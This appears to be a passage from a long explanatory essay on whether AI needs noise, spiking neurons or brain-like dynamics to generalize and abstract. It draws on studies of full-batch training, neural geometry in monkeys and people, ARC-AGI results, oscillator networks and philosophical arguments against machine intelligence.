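When developers train a neural network with gradient descent, they nearly always calculate each change to the weights from a small random batch of training examples, called a minibatch. This takes much less computation than measuring the error on every example, but it gives only a noisy estimate of the best change. Some researchers believed that this noise was the main reason neural networks generalize so well.

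Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this belief by training an image classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once. At first its accuracy on new images fell by about 20 percentage points, but a series of changes recovered nearly all of the loss:

| Training method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Random minibatches of 128 images | 95.70% |
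| All images at once, with the same settings | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many steps, with the step size raised gradually | 87.36% |
| Also a limit on the size of each change to the weights | 93.85% |
| Also an explicit penalty and larger steps | 95.54% |
| The same penalty, calculated over smaller blocks of images | 95.68% |

The penalty in the last two rows works on a principle similar to Bishop's. Earlier theorists had calculated that minibatches favour weights at which the error is nearly flat for each batch separately. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into fixed blocks and penalized the steepness of the error on each block. By contrast, adding random numbers to each weight change lowered the accuracy to 61 percent, so noise needs the right structure to help.

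These runs still used randomly flipped and cropped images. To remove this source of noise, the researchers made ten altered versions of each image in advance and kept them fixed. The classifier then reached 95.11 percent accuracy without minibatches and 95.20 percent with them. A random number generator had chosen the initial weights and the altered images, but the training itself was deterministic.

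The method also worked on four other image networks. Three did slightly better than with minibatches, and one did about half a percentage point worse. One benchmark with ten categories can't show whether noise helps with reasoning or with learning from a few examples, but these results refute the claim that networks must train on noisy estimates to generalize.

Training on everything at once also takes much more computation. The classifier went through its data 3,000 times, compared with 300 times with minibatches. A large language model may go through most of its training text only about once, so 3,000 passes would take thousands of times as much computation. Small batches may therefore be necessary in practice, but they don't have to be random. When Geiping and colleagues used the same minibatches in the same order on every pass, accuracy was still 95.25 percent. They traced the small drop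 in accuracy to a part of the network that depends on how images are grouped.

### How noise can make a code discrete

Categories are usually discrete. An animal in a child's picture book is a dog or a cat, even though drawings of dogs and cats vary continuously. Noise can push a network toward discrete codes, which is the most direct link between noise and abstraction.

In *Semantic Hashing*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton wanted to give documents on similar subjects similar codes of 0s and 1s. They trained a network to compress each document's counts of 2,000 common words into a narrow layer of, for example, 32 units and then reconstruct the counts. Each of these units had a sigmoidal output, which can take any value between 0 and 1. To push the outputs toward 0 or 1, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each unit's input during training.

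To see why this works, suppose one unit has to signal whether a document is about sport. It receives a positive input if the answer is yes and an equally large negative input if it is no. The rest of the network takes any output above 0.5 as a yes:

| Inputs for "no" and "yes" | Outputs without noise | Chance of a correct reading with noise |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 60% |
| −4 and 4 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 84% |
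| −10 and 10 | 0.00005 and 0.99995 | 99.4% |

Training therefore makes the inputs large, which pushes the outputs close to 0 or 1. The unit cannot reliably send a third message, such as "partly about sport", with an output of 0.5, because that requires an input near 0, and noise of this size would often move the output anywhere between 0.02 and 0.98. Spreading the inputs further apart would not help much, because inputs of 10 and 30 both give an output of almost exactly 1.

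After training, the outputs clustered near 0 and 1, and the researchers could round them to get binary codes. They also tried penalizing outputs between 0 and 1, but noise worked better. They drew the noise values for each document before training and kept them fixed, which they called "deterministic noise", so the noise did not have to be unpredictable. A lecture by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Deep autoencoders for document retrieval and visualization*, adds that Alex Krizhevsky later found it easier to use units that switch on or off at random during training.

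Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained the network without subject labels, but its 128-bit codes still grouped documents by subject. The noise probably didn't cause this grouping, because documents on the same subject use similar words, and a narrow layer has to use these similarities to reconstruct the word counts. The noise made the codes binary, but a code can be discrete without being abstract. For example, if a library numbers its books in the order they arrive, each book gets a discrete code that doesn't reflect its subject.

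### Noise as a way to try new actions

A learner that always acts the same way never finds out whether another action would work better. Young zebra finches learn to sing by producing highly variable sounds and gradually coming closer to the song of an adult tutor. *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee, 2005) investigated the source of this variation.

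The researchers injected a drug that blocks spikes into young birds' LMAN, a brain area that sends signals to the area that controls singing. When the birds began to sing again about an hour later, their songs were much more uniform. In six birds, an index of how much each syllable varied fell from 0.46 to about 0.26. Their songs were less variable than those of adults singing alone, and the variation returned by the next day. A second drug, which silences neurons without affecting nerve fibres that only pass through the area, had a similar effect.

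Ölveczky and colleagues also recorded from LMAN neurons while young birds sang. A neuron's spikes differed greatly from one performance to the next, with an average correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.90 for neurons in the song-control area of adults. Most of the LMAN neurons they tested were still weakly related to the song, so the area may both produce the variation and steer it toward better versions.

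The experiment did not test whether the birds could learn without this variation. Earlier studies had found that young birds with permanent damage to LMAN develop a poor song that becomes fixed too soon, while the same damage in adults has little immediate effect. Losing the variation may explain the poor learning, but the damage also changes connections in the song-control area. The variation also may not come from physical noise. The researchers mention two possible sources: random transmitter release and the complex dynamics of the network, which could be deterministic.

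#### Identical answers from a language model

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they use reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn high scores more likely. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

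Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and assigns a probability of 80 percent to the wrong answer, 398, and 20 percent to the right answer, 408. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model answers eight times and always chooses its most probable answer, it writes 398 every time. Every score then equals the average, 0, so the model learns nothing.

If the model instead chooses its answers at random according to its probabilities, two of the eight might be correct. The average score is then 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training now makes 408 more likely. There is still a 17 percent chance that all eight answers are wrong, in which case the model again learns nothing from the question.

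The method needs different answers, but they don't have to be random. A program could try the model's most probable answers in order. With only two possible answers, it could also calculate the exact average effect of sampling. That calculation is impossible for long answers, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10<sup>470</sup> different answers of 100 tokens. The program could also compare each score with a fixed standard, such as 0.5, instead of the group's average. Training would then make 398 less likely until the model switched to 408, even without randomness. Random sampling is popular because it takes little compute and gives varied answers without anyone having to design the search.

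### Dreams as protection against overfitting

Hoel (2021), in *The overfitted brain*, proposed that dreams evolved to keep the brain from overfitting to its daily experience. Dreams are hallucinatory, with little detail and odd storylines, and Hoel thinks they are useful because they are strange. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* describes his idea as adding corrupted inputs to memories so that they generalize better. This kind of noise has much more structure than random fluctuations in a neuron's voltage.

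According to TherapyToronto's *Study suggests strangeness of our dreams helps our brains generalize day-to-day experiences*, part of Hoel's evidence is that the most reliable way to make people dream about a real activity is to have them repeat a new task many times. He takes this as a sign that the brain is correcting for too much practice on one task. But people might also dream about a task simply because the brain replays whatever it has practised most.

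Hoel predicted that losing sleep would harm generalization more than memorization. The evidence on sleep's role in generalization is mixed. In *Mechanisms contributing to sleep-dependent memory generalization*, Lerner, Pilly and Moustafa (2022) write that sleep, particularly non-REM sleep, plays an important role, but that researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

*No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction* tested people's memory for the locations of faces. If people had learned the general pattern of locations, their errors should shift toward a "hotspot". This happened for 26.4 percent of faces, compared with 20.7 percent expected by chance, so people did generalize. But the figures were almost the same after a night's sleep (26.0 percent) and a night without sleep (26.9 percent). This result is evidence against a large effect of sleep on this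 task, but the experiment tests Hoel's idea only indirectly because the researchers did not vary dreaming separately from sleep.

Machines allow a cleaner test because a researcher can corrupt what a network replays and keep everything else the same. According to *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), Behrouz and colleagues found that a sleep phase with replay helped language models retain what they had learned. But they did not compare corrupted replay with accurate replay, so the benefit could have come from repetition alone. Even if corruption did help, a deterministic program could produce the corruption.

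### The noise in current AI systems

Conventional AI systems use a lot of noise. Random number generators set a network's initial weights, shuffle its training data and, if developers use dropout, choose which units to switch off during training. They also pick the tokens when a language model writes an answer or generates attempts during reinforcement learning. These systems do not use spikes, so their success is evidence against a need for spikes, but not against a need for noise.

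Models can learn from training in which the noise is usually pseudorandom, which is evidence against a need for physical randomness. A developer who starts with the same values and repeats every calculation in the same order will get the same trained model. In practice, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change the rounding. Geiping and colleagues checked that such differences did not explain their results.

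To show that general intelligence does not need noise, someone would have to train and run a generally intelligent system without any. Developers can easily run a language model without deliberate noise by selecting its most probable token at every step. They could also train a large one without noise, but they have little reason to try when pseudorandom numbers take almost no computation to generate.

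Anyone who thinks AI falls short of human intelligence because it lacks noise has to say which kind of noise is missing. Neurons in the brain are noisy all the time, whereas a trained language model usually has deliberate noise only in its choice of tokens. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by adding noise to a model's internal signals while it works on abstraction problems. If pseudorandom noise improved its answers, the noise would be useful, but any ordinary computer could provide it.

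## Abstraction in brains and in networks without spikes

Researchers test for abstraction in two main ways. They record a network's activity and check whether its code for a variable carries over to new situations, or they set puzzles that depend on an abstract rule. Both methods work on brains and machines, so researchers can give a network without spikes the same tests as a monkey or a person.

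### Measuring whether a code is abstract

Suppose a few neurons respond to pictures in four conditions: photos of cats, photos of dogs, drawings of cats and drawings of dogs. A researcher trains a decoder to tell cats from dogs using only the photos, then tests it on the drawings. The decoder takes a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates and compares it with a cut-off. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the decoder's accuracy on the untrained conditions "cross-condition generalization performance".

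Here are two ways the neurons could represent the pictures, with firing rates in spikes per second:

| Picture | Rates of neurons A and B | Score, 2A + B | Rates of neurons C, D, E and F | Score, D − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | 10, 10 | 30 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | −20 |
| Dog photo | 30, 20 | 80 | 0, 20, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Cat drawing | 5, 25 | 35 | 0, 0, 20, 0 | 0 |
| Dog drawing | 25, 35 | 85 | 0, 0, 0, 20 | 0 |

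In the first code, changing a cat to a dog adds 20 to neuron A's firing rate and 10 to neuron B's, whether the picture is a photo or a drawing. A decoder trained on the photos can double A's rate, add B's, and answer "dog" if the total is above 55. It also classifies both drawings correctly, although neither neuron responds only to the animal.

In the second code, each picture has its own neuron. Training on photos puts no weight on E or F, so both drawings score 0 and the decoder can't tell them apart. A decoder trained on all four pictures could tell cats from dogs with either code. The second code therefore contains the information, but not in a form that lets a decoder trained on photos classify drawings.

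Bernardi and colleagues average the accuracy over every choice of training and test conditions. They call a variable abstract if this average is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions placed at random.

An abstract code limits how the pictures can be grouped. No weighted sum of A and B can separate the cat photo and dog drawing from the other two pictures, because the rates of A and B add up to the same totals (35 and 45) in both pairs. The same problem stopped a single threshold unit from detecting coincidences. The second code allows any grouping. A network can get much of the benefit of both codes by distorting the first one a little, for example by adding a neuron that fires weakly for dog drawings alone.

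### Recordings from monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed for all the images at once, without warning, and later changed back.

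The two sets of rules formed two contexts, which the monkeys could only infer from what had recently happened. After the context switched, they usually got the first image wrong. But they then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they were not relearning each image separately. Once they had inferred the context, they were right about 90 percent of the time.

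Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The researchers tested all 35 using each neuron's activity over 900 ms, nearly all of it before the next image appeared. A decoder trained on every condition could read most of the groupings in all three brain areas, but very few were abstract. These included the context and the reward value of the previous trial in all three areas, and the previous action in the two frontal areas. The decoder could also read the previous action in the hippocampus, but it was not abstract there.

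The neural representation of context was also less abstract just before the monkeys made mistakes. Cross-condition accuracy was lower on error trials by 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and by about 7 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 5 to 7 points, but those estimates were much noisier. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant. The data link abstraction to good performance, but they don't clearly show that it matters more than how well context can be decoded.

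Animals acquire this geometry as they learn. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* measured how strongly individual cells distinguished two contexts, each of which could be signalled by a colour from either of two pairs. Early in learning, a cell's preference with one pair did not predict its preference with the other (correlation −0.15, not significantly different from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair also worked on the other.

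*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis et al., 2024) reports a similar geometry in people. The researchers recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgery patients who were doing a task that required inference. Only the hippocampus represented several of the task's variables abstractly at the same time, and only after patients had learned to make the inference. Patients ended up with similar codes whether they learned by trial and error or from verbal instructions.

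In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) used a less restricted task, in which people steered a character with a joystick to hunt virtual prey. Individual hippocampal neurons responded to a mixture of the player's position, the prey's and predator's positions, and the player's gaze direction. Neurons A and B in the example above mix variables in a similar way.

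These neurons all communicate with spikes, but Bernardi and colleagues found the abstract codes after averaging each neuron's activity over nearly a second. Averaging discards the exact timing of the spikes and leaves one number per neuron, which is also what a unit in a conventional neural network produces. The best evidence for abstraction in single neurons therefore doesn't depend on precise spike timing, though the brain may still use it to build the codes or read them out.

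### The same geometry in conventional networks

Bernardi and colleagues looked for this geometry in a conventional network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained it with backpropagation, the usual way of working out how each weight affects the error, to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. The eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. After training, a decoder could read all 35 groupings from the last hidden layer, but only the two the network had learned to report were abstract.

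They also trained a conventional network by reinforcement learning on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. The results varied between runs, but in a considerable fraction of them the last layer represented the context abstractly, even though the input did not explicitly include it.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied what causes such codes to form. They described each object with five hidden variables, like the colour and shape of a berry. They scrambled these into a code with about 190 dimensions, in which each object activated only about 4 percent of units. A decoder trained on half of the possible objects did badly on the other half.

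They then gave the scrambled code to a feedforward network and trained it on several sorting tasks at once. Each task divided the objects with a randomly placed flat boundary, so the answer usually depended on all five variables. To test for abstraction, they trained a decoder on a new sorting task using half of the range of objects and tested it on the other half. The decoder did poorly when the network had been trained on only one or two tasks, but its accuracy passed 90 percent with eight. With nine, a stricter test that required decoding the exact value of a variable also gave good results.

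This happens because a network that learns one task can discard everything except the answer. Suppose it only has to decide whether a fruit is ripe, which depends on the fruit's colour and firmness. The last hidden layer then needs only one number, a mixture of the two. If the network must also decide whether the fruit will survive a journey, which depends more on firmness, the layer needs a second number. One weighted sum of these two numbers can then recover colour, and another can recover firmness. Johnston and Fusi showed that, in general, training strengthens a part of the layer's activity with as many dimensions as there are tasks or hidden variables, whichever is fewer.

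The tasks must share the same variables for an abstract code to form. When the researchers divided the range of objects into a grid and assigned each cell to a category at random, the tasks had almost nothing in common and the code did not form. But networks that learned 15 of the original tasks kept a strongly abstract code even when they also learned more than 45 random ones. When each task applied only to some of the objects, the networks needed 14 tasks instead of eight to reach 90 percent. Changing the width or depth of the network made little difference.

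*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar experimental result for recurrent networks, which have feedback. When trained on several tasks, these networks formed codes shared between the tasks.

Abstract geometry therefore does not require spikes, and Johnston and Fusi's networks also formed it without feedback. It depended on the tasks having something in common. But the researchers chose the five variables and designed tasks around them, so we can learn little from these experiments about how a system would discover a useful variable outside such controlled tasks. The researchers also compared only the final codes of brains and networks, and a brain might reach the same code from far fewer examples than a network.

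### Spiking models that work out a rule

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common intelligence test, shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The test-taker must work out how the figures change along each row and pick the missing one from several options. In 2011 Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith described a network of spiking neurons that solves these problems.

A year later, Eliasmith and colleagues included a related method in Spaun, a model of the brain with 2.5 million spiking neurons. Spaun looks at images of digits and writes its answers with a simulated arm. If the first row is 1, 11, 111, the second is 4, 44, 444 and the third begins 5, 55, it can complete the row with 555.

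Both models represent each figure as a long list of numbers and combine lists with an operation that in effect adds several hundred angles at once. A single angle is enough to show how they find a rule. Suppose the code for 1 is 20 degrees and the code for each following number is 25 degrees larger. The first row is 1, 2, 3, the second is 4, 5, 6, and the third is 5, 6 and a gap. The model measures the change between neighbouring figures within each row. Its neurons are imprecise, so the five measurements might be 23, 27, 26, 24 and 25 degrees. Their average is 25, and adding this to the code for 6 (145 degrees) gives 170 degrees, the code for 7.

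The model works out the rule for each matrix from the matrix itself, which is a real case of abstraction from a few examples. But Rasmussen and Eliasmith made this easier by translating the drawings into lists of numbers by hand and giving the model separate modules for different types of rule. They also chose number codes in which each step along the number line is the same operation, so "add one" was already built into the codes.

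Most of Spaun's connections were not learned either. The researchers decided what each group of neurons should calculate, and software then solved for weights that made the spiking neurons approximate that calculation. Spaun learned to recognize handwritten digits from images, and one of its other tasks involved learning from reward, but it did not learn from experience how to look for a rule.

These models are good evidence that spiking neurons can do this sort of reasoning, but not that only spiking neurons can, because an ordinary program can do the same addition of angles in a few lines.

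### The ARC-AGI puzzles and their scores

The best-known puzzles of this kind for machines come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019. Its tasks have the same format as the earlier puzzle about keeping the largest shape, and the solver must get every cell of the test grid right. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. Chollet based the tasks on knowledge that people have from an early age, such as what an object is and how to count.

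ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder tasks. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to explore to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the tests and has published these scores for the two newer versions:

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |
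| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

All three systems come from OpenAI. A harness is the software that gives a model information about the game and carries out the model's moves.

Conclusions drawn from a model's failure on a test can quickly go out of date. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that people scored much higher than GPT-4 on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format, each built around one of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Two years later, o3 scored slightly higher than people on those puzzles when it received the grids as text.

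To count GPT-5.6 Sol's score as evidence that abstraction does not need spikes, we need to know that the system has no spikes, that it solved the puzzles by forming the right abstractions, and that the network itself formed them.

#### Whether the best models are conventional

OpenAI has not published the full designs of its models. The "T" in GPT stands for transformer, and nothing suggests that its newest models use spikes, but outsiders cannot check this. Open-weight models provide firmer evidence because anyone can download and inspect them.

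Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested eight of these on 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. A program generated the puzzles and people checked them, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each puzzle had three worked examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 percent of the test grids exactly right, and Gemma-4-31B got 58.0 percent. These scores are less impressive than OpenAI's, which came from a different test, but they come from models whose design researchers can check.

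#### Whether the models use the right rule

A system can produce the right grid for the wrong reason. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve ConceptARC's 480 test items and state the rule for each. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended rule that still fitted the examples, or wrong, and did the same for rules that people had written in an earlier study.

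In one task, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule correctly. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The colour numbers were used only to write the grids as text, so a person looking at the coloured grids could not have used them.

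With text grids and access to Python, o3 got 75.6 percent of the items right, and people got 73 percent. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27 percent of its correct grids, compared with about 7 percent for people. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people were given pictures and the models were given numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave for correct grids. They concede that people might use similar shortcuts if they worked from text.

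By these figures, o3 still produced a correct grid and stated an intended rule on up to 55 percent of the items. A stated rule may not be the one a model used, although the rules and grids agreed in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked. Accounting for shortcuts therefore lowers the estimate of how much o3 abstracts, but the estimate stays well above zero.

Beger and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in GPT-5.2, a newer model, by replacing the ten colour numbers with symbols such as "&" and "@". The puzzles stayed the same, but the scores fell:

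| Test | Scores with numbers, two runs | Scores with symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

A solver that had fully abstracted from the notation would have done equally well with either one. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model to the usual notation. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's much higher ARC-AGI-2 score would also fall with a change of notation.

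Scores can also understate a model's ability. When o3 was given the puzzles as images and could use Python, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2 percent of them but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent. It often misjudged the size of the grid, so some of its failures were visual.

#### Whether the rule holds up

Someone who understands a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93 percent of Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, but it solved all ten on only 23 percent. With the same overall accuracy, it would have solved all ten on about 63 percent of the puzzles if it had either known the rule and applied it without error or not known it at all. If its successes were scattered at random, the figure would have been about 1 percent. The actual result lies between the two, which could mean that the model often finds a rule that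 covers only some cases, or that it finds the right rule but misapplies it.

It did best on spatial concepts, getting 83 percent of grids right for finding the centre. It did much worse on comparing or counting objects, scoring 36 percent for "same and different" and 33 percent for counting.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles' worked examples. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6 percent of the test grids right and solved 2 percent of puzzles completely. With 24 examples per puzzle, it got 77.4 percent right and solved 58.3 percent completely, well ahead of Qwen. (A smaller model that reuses its layers in a loop scored 7.4 percent with three examples.)

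The same kind of network could therefore apply the rules far more reliably when given eight times as many examples. This fits Overmann's complaint that conventional networks learn too slowly, since people are meant to solve such puzzles from three examples. But this network started without the years of experience with objects that people bring to the puzzles.

#### Whether the network forms abstractions inside

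Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after it had read the three examples of each puzzle. They then checked whether the states for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer to each other than to the states for other puzzles. Chance level was 50 percent.

The figure rose from 61.6 percent in the model's first layer to 73.4 percent in a later layer, higher than for puzzles that shared a layout (62.5 percent) or one of the 16 concepts (64.5 percent). To rule out that the model was only responding to how the grids looked, the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar. The figure hardly changed, at 71.6 percent, while a comparison based on visual features alone reached 60.0 percent. The small transformer grouped puzzles by operation even more strongly, at 86.2 percent.

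These networks have therefore formed categories such as "recolour" that cover puzzles with different layouts and rules. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the models use these categories to solve the puzzles. One could test this by shifting a model's internal state for one puzzle toward a different category and checking whether the model then applies the wrong operation.

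#### What the harness contributes

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. It scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent on a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others.

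The difference hardly matters for the question of spikes, because the harness is an ordinary program, also without spiking neurons. It matters more for the claim that intelligence needs brain-like dynamics. In a long game, a player has to remember what it has tried and act on that memory. A brain does this with its own continuing activity, while Astra gets part of its memory from text that the harness stores and feeds back to it.

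## Whether oscillation, feedback and other brain dynamics are needed

Two philosophical arguments are based on the idea that the way a brain's activity changes over time is fundamentally different from what a computer does. The first is that cognition is a continuous process and not a computation, and the second is that no computer could run an adequate model of a mind. Engineers have built networks with oscillations, feedback or several time scales and compared them with networks that lack these features.

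### Van Gelder and the Watt governor

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed the dynamical hypothesis. It holds that natural cognitive systems are dynamical systems, whose quantities change together over time, and that scientists should explain them with tools such as differential equations instead of treating them as computers that manipulate symbols.

His main example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and start again. Watt's device has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and a linkage narrows the valve, which slows the engine down. Van Gelder described the arms with this equation:

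$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is friction. With arms 30 cm long, a spindle turning 60 times a minute holds them at 34 degrees, and one turning 66 times a minute holds them at 47 degrees. The speed and the angle affect each other at the same time. Van Gelder argued that the angle is therefore not a symbol that stands for the speed in some later calculation.

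His hypothesis was about natural cognition. An argument against intelligent computers needs more premises:

1. The governor controls an engine without symbols or separate steps of calculation.
2. Cognition works in a similar way, because the brain, the body and the environment continuously affect one another.
3. A digital computer works with symbols in separate steps.
4. Separate steps cannot do what continuous interaction does.
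5. Therefore a digital computer cannot do what cognition does.

Premise 4 fails even for engines, because a digital controller only has to be fast compared with the thing it controls. If an engine's speed can change by at most 1 percent in a tenth of a second, a controller that checks it every millisecond will never miss a change of more than about 0.01 percent. Modern cars control their idling speed digitally.

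Premise 2 has more support. In *Grace Hwang and Joe Monaco discuss the future of NeuroAI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Joe Monaco, a neuroscientist who works for the US BRAIN Initiative, said that researchers too often stop once they have found a representation in the brain. He thinks they also have to explain behaviour, which he described as a moment-to-moment coupling between brain, body and environment. But he said that nobody can ignore internal representations, and gave the brain's maps of space as perhaps the clearest example. If he is right, a machine may need a body or a simulated world to learn in, but it could still run on a digital computer.

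A digital network can also be a dynamical system. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, call a network dynamical if it has an internal state that changes by a rule and influences later outputs. A network that updates its state in discrete steps meets this definition.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible on any computer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

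1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and body.
2. To give a machine this ability, engineers would need a mathematical model that adequately captures how the system behaves.
3. No such model of a complex system is possible.
4. A computer can only run mathematical models.
5. Therefore no computer can have general intelligence.

Premise 3 rests on several properties of complex systems. These systems are chaotic and depend on context, energy constantly flows through them, and the ways their parts interact change as the parts change. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that data from such a system's past do not reliably represent its future, and that neither equations nor machine learning can therefore capture it.

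A simulation of a chaotic system can be useful even though it can't predict the system's exact state far ahead. One simple chaotic system starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). An error in the starting number doubles at each step on average, so an error of one part in ten billion makes the simulated sequence useless for predicting the real one after about 33 steps. But for nearly every starting number, both sequences spend a third of their time below 0.25. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon have different thoughts from the original and still think equally well.

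Premise 2 is weaker still, because matching an ability does not require predicting anyone who has it. Two people can both speak English although neither can predict the other's next sentence. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling a player's brain. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of intelligence. Training a network similarly produces a program that works without anyone deriving it from a theory of the brain.

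Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, while conversation and social life don't. A model trained on past data is indeed not guaranteed to cope when the world changes. People aren't either, and they cope by continuing to learn. Whether machines can learn well enough to do the same is an empirical question. Researchers can test it with tasks that did not exist during training, but they can't settle it with a general argument about complex systems.

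### How oscillators compute

Many groups of neurons in the brain become more and less active in a regular rhythm. The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto's model shows how such rhythms can interact. Each oscillator has a phase θ<sub>i</sub>, which is its position in its cycle, and a natural speed ω<sub>i</sub>. The others pull on it with strengths *K*<sub>ij</sub>:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

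Suppose two oscillators would run at 40 and 42 cycles a second on their own. If each pulls on the other with a strength of 10 per second, they settle at 41 cycles a second, with the naturally faster one 39 degrees ahead. If the strength is only 5, they never lock together. A network can use phase locking to show which features belong to the same object. Given an image of a red square and a blue circle, the units for "red" and "square" can share one phase while those for "blue" and "circle" share another.

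In 2025 Takeru Miyato and colleagues built a version of this idea called Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons. Each unit is a short list of numbers that represents a point on a sphere, and connected units rotate toward or away from each other over many steps. The researchers reported that the network did well at separating objects in images without labels, resisting images altered to fool it, and solving Sudokus. One control applied attention repeatedly but had no oscillating units. The oscillating network did much better than this control on Sudokus with fewer given digits than those in its training set.

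Both networks worked in repeated steps, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. But the oscillating units differ from ordinary ones both in rotating and in having to keep a fixed length, and comparing whole networks can't show which property helped.

Felix Effenberger and colleagues tested a simpler kind of oscillator, also in 2025. Each unit behaves like a swing with some friction, so it responds most strongly to pushes that match its own rhythm, called its natural frequency. If the friction is fairly low, pushes at that frequency might move it five times as far as a constant push of the same strength, while pushes at twice that frequency would move it only a third as far as the constant push.

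The main task was to recognize handwritten digits from pixels that arrived one at a time. The oscillating networks learned faster, tolerated more noise and needed fewer parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) than recurrent networks whose units did not oscillate. Giving the units different frequencies improved the results further.

This is evidence that oscillation can make learning more efficient, but the task suits oscillators. The images are 28 pixels wide, so a vertical stroke produces a signal about every 28 steps, and a unit that oscillates at that rate will detect it. The advantage might be smaller on tasks without a regular rhythm. Conventional networks also recognize handwritten digits very accurately, so the experiment does not show that the task requires oscillation. The oscillators were simulated on an ordinary computer.

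### Timing and forgetting

The Continuous Thought Machine, introduced earlier, represents information by how pairs of units rise and fall together. Suppose units A and B both have the activity 1, 0, 1, 0 over four steps, while unit C has 0, 1, 0, 1. All three average 0.5. Multiplying two units' activities at each step and adding the products gives 2 for A and B but 0 for A and C, so the network can use timing information that averaging would discard.

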